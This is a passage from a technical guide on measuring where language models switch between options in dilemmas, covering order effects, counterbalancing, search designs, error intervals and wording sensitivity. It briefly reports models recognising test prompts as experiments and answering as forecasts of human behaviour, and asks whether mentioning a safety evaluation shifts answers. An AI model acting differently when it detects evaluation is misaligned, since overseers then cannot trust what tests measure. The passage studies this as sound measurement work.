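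DeepSeek chose row 7, where the earlier reward is 14 cents. It then identified the prompt as a classic experiment in economics and psychology, and explained that, to give a believable answer, it had estimated where people commonly switch. When the researchers repeated the question, it chose row 5 and described both rows as plausible for a human. Gemini chose row 6 and also identified the experiment. It later called its choice a calculated example of typical human reasoning. Qwen3 explained its own two answers in much the same way.

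If these explanations are right, the switching row is a forecast of human behaviour, not an exchange rate that the model would apply on a user's behalf. But they are only weak evidence, because a model's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer. DeepSeek's explanation also wrongly gives the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when it is 43%.

Asking each question in a fresh context only partly hides the experiment from the model. One row of a price list reveals less than eight rows do, but a choice between 19 cents next week and 20 cents in four weeks is odd enough to suggest an experiment on its own. A dilemma embedded in an ordinary task would be harder to recognise as a test.

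In a related test in the 2026 benchmark, Mikaelson and colleagues added one of about 30 sentences to the prompt. Some announced a study of AI risk preferences or a safety evaluation, some described a previous choice that had worked out well, and others were irrelevant, such as a remark that it was Tuesday. Even after they excluded the most variable fifth of the results, Claude Opus 5's indifference point ranged over 0.907 tokens. The other three models' indifference points varied by 0.001 tokens or less. The published figure combines all the sentences, so we can't tell whether mentioning a study had more effect than mentioning Tuesday. The excluded results could also include those for sentences that affected the three stable models.

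### The order of the options within a question

Even a fresh context contains one order effect, because one of the two options has to come first. Reversing their order moved Claude Opus 5's indifference point by 0.950 tokens in the benchmark. The other three models' indifference points again did not change.

On moral dilemmas, the effects of the answer format are more widespread. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with 23 settings, most of which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. In every setting, the answers measurably favoured at least one answer word, label, position or type of verdict. In yes-or-no questions, the Gemini models leaned towards whichever answer came first, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect leaned towards the last. With other labels, the same model could lean the other way, so an experimenter can't remove position bias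 by subtracting a fixed amount for each model.

Huang describes the pull as a sideways shift of the choice curve. Applied to a varying stake, with m for the size of the shift, this gives

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − θ ± m)/s)),

with a plus sign when the second option is in the favoured position and a minus sign when it is not. The indifference point is θ − m in one order and θ + m in the other. For Gemini 3 Flash, Huang's fit puts the position shift at about 0.4 spreads. The simulated respondent with a shift of that size would flip at 182 people in one order and 219 in the other. The earlier example of a pull of 3 in the log-odds, with flips at 100 and 400 people, is a shift of three spreads.

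The shift matters only when the model is close to undecided. At 1 person or 10,000 people, the simulated respondent's log-odds are so far from zero that a pull of 3 doesn't change its choice. Passing the end-point test in both orders is therefore not evidence that a model lacks position bias. In a search, though, most questions fall near the point where the model is undecided, and the bias has the most effect there.

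Reasoning reduces the problem in some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at its maximum setting, its position effect shrank from −0.13 to −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it still favoured one of the answer words. A low reasoning setting may not help, since this model wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls at that setting.

### What counterbalancing does

*Counterbalancing* means asking each question equally often in both orders. The shift is +m in half of the answers and −m in the other half, so at the true indifference point θ the two probabilities add up to one and the pooled curve crosses one half. This works for a shift of any size, as long as the size of the shift and the spread are the same in both orders.

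The shape of the pooled curve can still mislead, as in the earlier example of a model that changes its choice at 150 or 270 people depending on the order. The table shows the simulated respondent with a pull of 3 in the log-odds.

| People harmed | "Reveal" in the favoured position | "Keep" in the favoured position | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 141 | 82% | 1% | 41% |
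| 200 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 282 | 99% | 18% | 59% |
| 400 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 800 | 100% | 95% | 98% |

Within each order, the probability of revealing rises from 25% to 75% as the number of people increases by a factor of 1.7. In the pooled answers, the same rise requires a factor of 4, so the spread looks almost three times as large as it is. At 200 people, the model looks undecided in the pooled answers, although it gives a clear answer in each order.

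This plateau begins to form when m exceeds about 1.3 spreads and the pooled curve becomes flatter at θ than on either side. As m grows, the plateau widens and settles at 50%. Claude Opus 5's flips in the two orders are 0.950 tokens apart, and the rungs are one token apart, so a rung will usually lie between the two flips.

The remedy is to fit the curve with a term for the order, as Mikaelson and colleagues did:

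log-odds of the second option = β0 + γ × order + β1 × stake.

If order is +1 in one arrangement and −1 in the other, m is the absolute value of γ/β1, and θ and s follow from β0 and β1 as before. One fit gives the exchange rate, the position bias and the true spread.

When the flip is sharper in one order than in the other, even the pooled crossing is wrong. Suppose the respondent flips at 100 people with a spread of 0.05 in one order, and at 400 people with a spread of 0.15 in the other. The pooled curve crosses one half at 141 people, because the sharper flip pulls the crossing towards 100, while the midpoint of two separate fits is 200. Fitting each order separately also shows the difference in spread.

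Randomizing the option order for each question is a poor substitute in an adaptive search. With a pull of 3, the respondent would reveal the secret at 100 people 25% of the time, compared with 5% without the pull. When that happened, a bisection starting at 100 would discard the correct half of the range. It is safer to run a separate search for each order, as with staircases, or to ask both orders at each stake, moving the stake up after two "keep" answers and down after two "reveal" answers. If the model repeatedly picks the option in the same position, the stake probably lies between the flips for the two orders, and the program can search for each flip separately.

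### What counterbalancing leaves in place

Reversing the order of the options cancels only the biases that depend on that order. In a yes-or-no question, a model may also favour the word "yes" or "no", or favour approving over rejecting regardless of the wording. Printing "no" before "yes" does not change what either word means, so these biases remain in the result.

These biases can be large. On a scale with a maximum of 1, Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards "no" and only 0.21 towards the last position. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias towards either word, but with neutral labels such as A and B it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. An audit that only reversed yes-or-no questions would have rated it among the least biased models in the study.

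In the refund experiment by Cedro and colleagues, "yes" meant accepting the money. A model that favours "yes" would accept lower refunds, so the experiment would underestimate the value the model assigns to the user's time. Reversing half of the questions, so that "yes" means declining, would cancel this bias. The questions could instead name two courses of action, such as keeping the secret and revealing it, so that neither option is a "yes".

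Huang also tried removing the answer format. The model stated its decision in its own words, and a second model classified the reply. Two judge models from different families classified 97.5% of 23,035 replies as committing to a course of action, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The prompt still has to describe the two courses in some order, so that order must still be counterbalanced.

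### Measuring the order effect on purpose

An experimenter who wants to know how much the presentation matters for a particular dilemma can measure it:

1. Find the indifference point with fresh contexts. Choose nine rungs around it, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and avoid round numbers.
2. Ask about the nine rungs in five ways: in fresh contexts, in one prompt with rising stakes, in one prompt with falling stakes, in a conversation with rising stakes, and in a conversation with falling stakes.
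3. Use each option order in half of the repetitions, and keep it constant within a prompt or conversation.
4. Alternate between the five conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next. A company can change a model without changing its name, and Huang documents a change in behaviour under an unchanged model name. Alternating spreads any such change over all five conditions.
5. Fit an indifference point for each condition with the order term above. To calculate the error, resample whole replies and whole conversations, because the answers within them are not independent.

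| Comparison of indifference points | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Rising against falling stakes, within one prompt or one conversation | The combined pull of earlier stakes and earlier answers |
| Average of rising and falling stakes against fresh contexts | The effect of seeing the other rungs at all |
| Half the distance between the two option orders | The position bias, m |

Asking questions in rising or falling order of stakes cannot separate anchoring from consistency, because low stakes and "keep" answers occur together. The program can separate them by inserting one earlier question, at 126 or 316 people, with an invented answer, "keep" or "reveal", before the real question at 200 people. The simulated respondent gives its less likely answer 12% of the time at both 126 and 316 people, so either invented answer is plausible.

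Asking 100 questions for each of the four combinations gives 400 answers. Comparing the 200 that follow "keep" with the 200 that follow "reveal" measures consistency, and comparing the 200 that follow a question about 126 people with the 200 that follow one about 316 measures anchoring. The standard error of each difference is about 5 percentage points, so the experiment would detect a true difference of 14 points about 80% of the time. For the simulated respondent, 14 points correspond to a shift of about 14% in the number of people.

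## Counting the queries and stating the error

The number of queries a search needs depends mostly on whether the model's choice flips sharply or gradually. If the flip is sharp, bisection needs far fewer queries than a price list. If it is gradual, random variation in the answers sets a minimum error, and designs differ in how close they come to it.

### When the flip is sharp

Suppose again that a model always keeps the secret below 210 people and always reveals it above. A price list with 41 rungs takes 41 queries and places the flip between 200 and 251 people. Bisection over the same rungs takes six queries. Asking every question on the list ten times takes 410 queries and gives the same gap.

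The difference grows with the precision required. To place the flip within a 1% gap, a list would need about 930 rungs and bisection ten questions.

One answer at each stake can't show whether the flip is sharp, so a few repeats are still useful. After the search, the experimenter can ask five more times at each end of the final gap. If the gap is 200 to 251 people, the simulated respondent, whose flip is gradual, has less than a 1% chance of answering "keep" all five times at 200 and "reveal" all five times at 251.

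### The information in one query

For a gradual flip, statisticians measure the value of a question by its *Fisher information*. It is large when a small change in the indifference point would noticeably change the probability of each answer. On the logistic choice curve, moving θ by a small amount changes the probability p of revealing by p(1 − p)/s times that amount. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p). The information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

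information = [p(1 − p)/s]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)/s².

This is largest when p is one half. For the simulated respondent, whose spread is 0.1, it falls quickly on either side of 200 people.

| People harmed | Chance of revealing | Information | Compared with a question at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 25 | 100% |
| 251 | 73% | 19.7 | 79% |
| 316 | 88% | 10.5 | 42% |
| 400 | 95% | 4.5 | 18% |
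| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.4% |

The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of a good estimate is about one over the square root of the total. With n questions, all at the indifference point, the total is n/(4s²), so the best possible standard error is

2s/√n.

For the simulated respondent, 40 such questions give an error of 0.032 on the logarithmic scale, or about 8% in the number of people. Halving that error takes 160 questions. The limit applies to sampled answers, not to log-odds readings.

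Placing every question at the indifference point requires already knowing where it is, so the formula is useful only as a standard for comparison.

### The error of a price list

A price list spreads its questions evenly. With rungs a distance d apart and m answers at each, the total information is m times the sum of p(1 − p)/s² over the rungs. If the rungs are close together, the sum is approximately an integral divided by d. The slope of the choice curve is p(1 − p)/s, and the curve rises from 0 to 1 over the whole range, so the integral of p(1 − p) is exactly s. The total information is therefore m/(ds), and the standard error is

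√(d × s / m).

With d and s both 0.1 and ten answers at each rung, this gives 0.032. The list needs 410 queries to match the precision of 40 ideally placed ones. In general, the useful share of a list's queries is about 4s divided by the length of the range. That is 10% here and would fall to 7% if the list went up to a million people instead of 10,000.

The formula works when neighbouring rungs are no more than about four spreads apart, but understates the error when they are further apart. For a model with a spread of 0.01, it gives an error of 0.01, or 2%, with the same 410 queries. But the rungs are then ten spreads apart, so the answers are usually unanimous on both sides of the flip, and the midpoint of the gap could be wrong by up to 12%.

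### Staircases and probabilistic searches

A staircase comes much closer to the ideal. With steps of 0.1, most of its questions fall close to the indifference point, so the average question provides 80% of the maximum information. Starting far from that point adds a few questions. By this calculation, a staircase like the earlier 20-question example would match the 410-query list after about 54 questions.

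A probabilistic search that knows the spread would need about 45.

The next table compares the designs for the simulated respondent. Errors are on the logarithmic scale, with the equivalent percentage in brackets. The figures for the lists come from the formula above, and those for bisection and one-way titration come from earlier sections. Those for the staircases and the probabilistic search were not simulated but approximated with the information formula. A *round* is a set of questions that a program can send at the same time.

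| Design | Queries | Rounds | Typical error | What else it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list, 41 rungs once | 41 | 1 | 0.10 (26%) | Several switches, though not whether they are noise |
| Price list, 41 rungs, 10 answers each | 410 | 1 | 0.032 (8%) | The whole curve, including large reversals |
| Bisection | 7 | 7 | 0.14 (37%) | Nothing |
| Bisection with five votes per step | 35 | 7 | 0.07 (17%) | Split votes near the flip |
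| Five bisections from shifted end points | 35 | 7 | 0.06 (15%) | A gradual flip, from the scatter of the results |
| One-way titration, once up and once down | 42 | about 24 | 0.10 (27%) | A gradual flip, from the gap between the series |
| One staircase | 40 | 40 | 0.037 (9%) | A rough estimate of the spread |
| Two staircases, from low and high stakes | 40 | 20 | 0.039 (9%) | Some cases of several crossings |
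| Probabilistic search with a known spread | 40 | 40 | 0.034 (8%) | Little away from the estimate |
| 40 questions at the true indifference point | 40 | 1 | 0.032 (8%) | Nothing |

The ranking depends on the spread, as it did in Chang's simulations.

Simulations can badly underestimate the error in real answers. Chang simulated a version of bisection that ends with the person setting a slider, and assumed a standard deviation of 20 for the slider position. In a published experiment that used this method, 122 people gave one of the amounts twice, and the differences between the two measurements had a standard deviation of 1,150. Because both measurements contain error, the standard deviation for a single measurement is 1,150/√2, or about 813, which is about 40 times the assumed figure.

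### The case for the longer list

The price list needs roughly eight times as many queries as a staircase for the same precision, but it has some advantages in return.

A staircase takes longer than a price list because each question depends on the previous answer. If a model takes 30 seconds to reply, the whole list takes about 30 seconds and a 40-question staircase takes 20 minutes. The difference matters less in a large study that runs many staircases in parallel.

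The list also measures the spread better. A question's information about the spread is

((x − θ)/s)² × p(1 − p)/s²,

which is zero at the indifference point and largest about 2.4 spreads away, where the model picks one option 92% of the time. The 410-query list estimates the simulated respondent's spread to within about 17%, and the 40-question staircase to within about 39%. A staircase would need roughly 200 questions to match the list. Its advantage is therefore about eight to one for the indifference point but only two to one for the spread.

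The list's remaining advantage is that it covers the entire range. Suppose a model starts revealing the secret at 200 people but goes back to keeping it at 3,000. The list would show the reversal clearly, because it has ten answers at each of the rungs around 3,000. A staircase that has settled near 200 places less than 2% of its questions outside the interval from 126 to 316, so it would almost certainly miss the reversal. The information formula doesn't account for such reversals, because it assumes that the logistic curve is correct.

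### Putting an interval around the estimate

The simplest way to estimate the error is to repeat the whole search several times and see how much the results vary. This works for any design and requires no formula, but it multiplies the number of queries, so experimenters usually calculate an interval from a single set of answers.

The *bootstrap* imitates repeating the experiment. A program draws a new data set of the same size at random from the original answers, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the curve again. Cedro and colleagues did this 2,000 times for each price. The standard deviation of the 2,000 fitted prices is the estimated standard error.

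If the answers at every rung are unanimous, an ordinary bootstrap within each rung reproduces the same data each time, so the error appears to be zero. Mikaelson and colleagues used a parametric bootstrap for their stability figures. It calculates a probability for each rung, moves it slightly towards one half, and simulates 50 new answers from it, so the simulated answers can vary even where the model gave the same answer 50 times.

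For the indifference points themselves, they used a *profile-likelihood interval*. The likelihood of a curve is the probability that it gives to the answers the model actually gave. For each candidate indifference point c, the program finds the slope that makes this probability as high as possible. It keeps c in the 95% interval if

2 × (best log-likelihood overall − best log-likelihood at c) ≤ 3.84.

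For a sharp flip, this interval covers almost the entire gap between two rungs.

A less consistent model can have a narrower interval, because the proportions in its mixed answers show how far the crossing is from each rung. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval was 0.96 tokens wide whether it chose for itself, a human or another AI. When Claude Opus 5 chose for a human, its answers were mixed near the flip and its interval was 0.25 tokens wide, from 7.86 to 8.11.

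An interval also shows whether the design can detect a difference between two conditions. Kimi K3's indifference point was clearly higher for itself, at 9.60 tokens (9.39 to 9.81), than for a human, at 7.76 (7.36 to 8.15). Smaller differences take far more queries to detect, because the error of a difference combines the errors of both estimates. With a 40-question staircase in each condition, an experimenter would detect a change of about 40% in the simulated respondent's indifference point four times out of five. Detecting a 10% change equally often would take about 460 questions per condition.

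### When the spread cannot be estimated

Almost deterministic answers give only an upper limit on the spread. Suppose a model flips halfway between two rungs that are 0.1 apart, and all ten answers at each rung agree. Such answers are nearly as likely with a spread of 0.01 as with one of 0.001 or 0.0001. Spreads above about 0.02 are implausible, because they would produce at least one unexpected answer at the nearest rungs at least about 80% of the time. The result to report is therefore "below about 0.02". A fitted value such as 0.004 would reflect the fitting program's settings, such as the size of its ridge penalty.

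*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* provides an example of how a meaningless interval can look convincing. In its stock-trading experiment, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy shares that were equally likely to rise or fall by stated percentages. In three of the six conditions, the choices were identical. The models never bought when the possible gain equalled the possible loss, as it did in 184 of the 1,350 trials in each condition.

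The study measured loss aversion as λ, where 1 means that losses and gains of the same size have equal weight. The fit for these conditions gave a λ of 1.106, with a 95% interval from 1.101 to 1.115. But any λ slightly above 1 would make the models refuse the even gambles, so the data show how the models treat ties and almost nothing about how much more a loss weighs than a gain.

The researchers put these estimates in brackets and did not interpret them. They treated loss aversion, and the difference in curvature between gains and losses, as unidentifiable whenever the fitted curve predicted at least 98% of the choices correctly. They did not apply this rule to the spread, but an experimenter could use a similar one there. The indifference point is less of a problem because unanimous answers still place it between two rungs.

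### Sampling error and changes of wording

All these intervals show how much the result would vary if the experimenter asked the same questions again. They don't include the variation from rewording the questions, which is often larger.

Cedro and colleagues repeated their price list for an hour's wait with ten changes to the prompt. The table shows some of the results in euros.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x22B |
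|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 5.32 | 11.09 | 7.95 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.92 | 3.23 | 10.50 | 0.55 |
| User writes in the first person | 0.92 | 2.49 | 6.74 | 2.93 |
| Female user | 0.96 | 6.39 | 8.87 | 5.41 |
| Male user | 0.96 | 6.15 | 8.57 | 8.29 |
| Appointment with a doctor | 0.96 | 5.82 | 7.95 | 31.98 |
| In Dutch | 1.72 | 10.88 | 29.99 | above 1,000 |
| In Chinese | above 1,000 | 4.76 | 5.94 | above 1,000 |

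The bootstrap gave a standard error of €0.30, or about 6%, for GPT-4o's original price of €5.32. Across all eleven prompts, its price ranged from €2.49 to €10.88. The standard deviation of these prices on a base-10 logarithmic scale is 0.18, a factor of about 1.5, which is nearly eight times the sampling error. With enough queries on the original prompt, the experimenter could have estimated its price to the cent, but would still have had little idea of the price in the next conversation.

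Some of the changes could reasonably affect the price, since a person may be less willing to delay a doctor than a hairdresser. Changing from third person to first more than halved GPT-4o's price, which is harder to justify. For most models, mentioning the user's gender also mattered more than which gender it was. While debugging, the researchers found a case where altering one space in the prompt switched Gemini 2.0 Flash from accepting to rejecting, even at a temperature of zero.

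Llama's prices appear unusually stable until the language changes. Stability over a few rewordings is therefore weak evidence of stability in general.

The 2026 benchmark allows a similar comparison for newer models. Its sampling figure of 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5 is the standard error multiplied by √n. If n is the 50 repetitions, the standard error is 0.044 tokens. When Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its meaning, the indifference point ranged over 0.860 tokens, even without the most variable fifth of the results. A range is naturally wider than a standard error, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If the shifts follow a bell curve and the remaining results are the middle 80%, the standard deviation between wordings is about 0.34 tokens, almost eight times the standard error.

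For Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, the corresponding ranges were 0.004 tokens or less. These near-zero ranges show that rewording did not move the flip past a rung, but they don't rule out smaller shifts. If a sharp flip moved from 9.2 to 9.8 tokens, it would stay between the same two rungs, and the fit would give 9.5 both times.

### When more queries on one wording stop helping

Let τ be the standard deviation of the indifference point between wordings, W the number of wordings, N the total number of queries and v the sampling variance of one query. If the experimenter averages the results over the wordings, the error is roughly

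√(τ²/W + v/N).

The first term falls only when the experimenter uses more wordings, so with one wording the error can never be smaller than τ. The second term depends only on the total number of queries.

Suppose τ is 0.1 for the dilemma about the secret, a little over half of GPT-4o's τ for the wait. One 40-question staircase on one wording then has a total error of about 28%. Spending 400 queries on ten staircases with that same wording reduces the error only to 26%, while spending them on one staircase for each of ten wordings reduces it to 8%.

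An experimenter can reasonably stop once the sampling error has fallen to half of τ, because it then adds only about 12% to the total error. For the simulated respondent, this takes about 24 staircase questions. An experimenter who doesn't know τ can estimate it by running short searches on about five wordings and subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the results.

Every new wording takes extra queries, because the experimenter has to repeat the end-point test and find the right region again. The average also applies only to wordings like the ones in the set. If a model has an indifference point of 50 people for half of the wordings and 800 for the other half, the geometric mean of 200 describes neither half, so it is better to report both points.

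### Testing the instrument on a known answer

An interval can be narrow around the wrong value, for example, if the program assigns the letters A and B to the wrong options. Researchers can find such errors by measuring an indifference point they already know.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did this with a game about costly help. An agent could keep a certain reward of 0.35 points, or give it up and pay a further k points to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's case. Scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded if the agent paid and failed if it did not. Success was worth 1 point, of which the agent received a share α. An agent that wants the most points for itself is therefore indifferent when

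α = 0.35 + k.

Malenfant varied the share at nine values of k, with 3,015 decisions per model, and estimated the share at which each model paid half the time. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate differed from the calculated value by 0.013, Nemotron-3 Ultra's by 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8's by 0.030.

The pooled results close to the boundary suggest where these small errors come from.

| Model | Paid when α was 0.05 too low | Paid at the boundary | Paid when α was 0.05 above it | Mean error |
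|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% | 0.024 |

A straight line between the neighbouring percentages crosses one half 0.014 below the boundary for Sol, 0.029 below it for Opus and 0.024 above it for Nemotron, almost exactly matching the reported errors. These errors therefore probably reflect how each model breaks a tie and how far apart the tested shares were, like the missing half token in the gambles. Testing more closely spaced shares around the boundary would show whether the models' real errors are smaller.

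Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, paid more than half the time at every share and cost, so they had no indifference point to estimate. Both answered correctly every time Malenfant asked which option earned more points, so poor arithmetic does not explain the result. Fable paid in 98% of the decisions where paying lost it points, and in some of its explanations it gave priority to protecting the other agent. A mismatch with the calculated value can therefore come from the model's values as well as from a faulty instrument.

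A close match at the boundary can hide a problem elsewhere, as it does for Opus 4.8. The model paid in 46% of all the decisions where paying lost it points, but in only 15% of those just below the boundary. It must have paid more often further below the boundary, so its choice curve does not rise steadily. A staircase near the boundary would have given a good estimate but missed this problem.

For a dilemma between values, the experimenter can set a known threshold by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "Reveal the secret if and only if at least 210 people would come to harm." A seven-question bisection from 1 to 10,000 people should then narrow the range to 205 to 221. Repeating the test with thresholds of 30 and 3,000, and in both option orders, checks the stakes, the reading of replies and the assignment of letters to options. It doesn't check how the search handles inconsistent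 answers, because a model that follows the instruction switches its choice abruptly at the threshold.

The simulated respondent can test that part. If the experimenter runs the complete search and analysis on it 1,000 times, about 950 of the 95% intervals should contain its true indifference point of 200 people. If only 700 do, the intervals are too narrow. Passing both tests shows that the instrument can find a stable indifference point, but not that the model has one for the real dilemma.

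### What to report

For the simulated respondent, a result might read: "200 people, 95% interval 169 to 237, from a 40-question staircase on one wording in fresh contexts." Readers need the following details to interpret such a result or repeat the measurement:

- The estimate in the units of the stake, with its interval and how the experimenter calculated it. For a sharp flip, this should include the two stakes on either side. For a censored result, it should be "above" or "below" the tested range.
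- The spread, or an upper limit if the answers were nearly deterministic.
- The full prompt, the option orders, the answer format, and whether the model saw earlier questions.
- Every stake at which the experimenter asked, the number of each answer and of refusals there, and the rules for choosing the next stake and stopping.
- The results for other wordings, with the variation between wordings stated separately from the sampling error.
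- The results of the end-point test, the search for other crossings, and any test on a known answer.
- The exact model name, the provider, the dates, the temperature and the reasoning setting.

The last item is sometimes hard to supply. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different providers. The researchers requested a temperature of 0.5, but the service didn't report the temperature the provider used, and some of the models accept only their own default. Since the spread is proportional to the temperature, a difference in spread between two such models may come from different temperature settings. The same model name could also refer to different versions over time, so the researchers limit their intervals to the configuration they tested, on the dates they tested it.

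Publishing the raw replies lets others find mistakes in how a program read them. These researchers checked their stored replies and found that the program had misread 25 of Grok 4.3's 2,400 ratings of how a gain or loss would feel. It took the last number in each reply as the rating, but Grok sometimes gave its rating first and then mentioned another number in its explanation. In 14 of the 25 cases, the wrong number was within the permitted range, so a range check could not have caught it.
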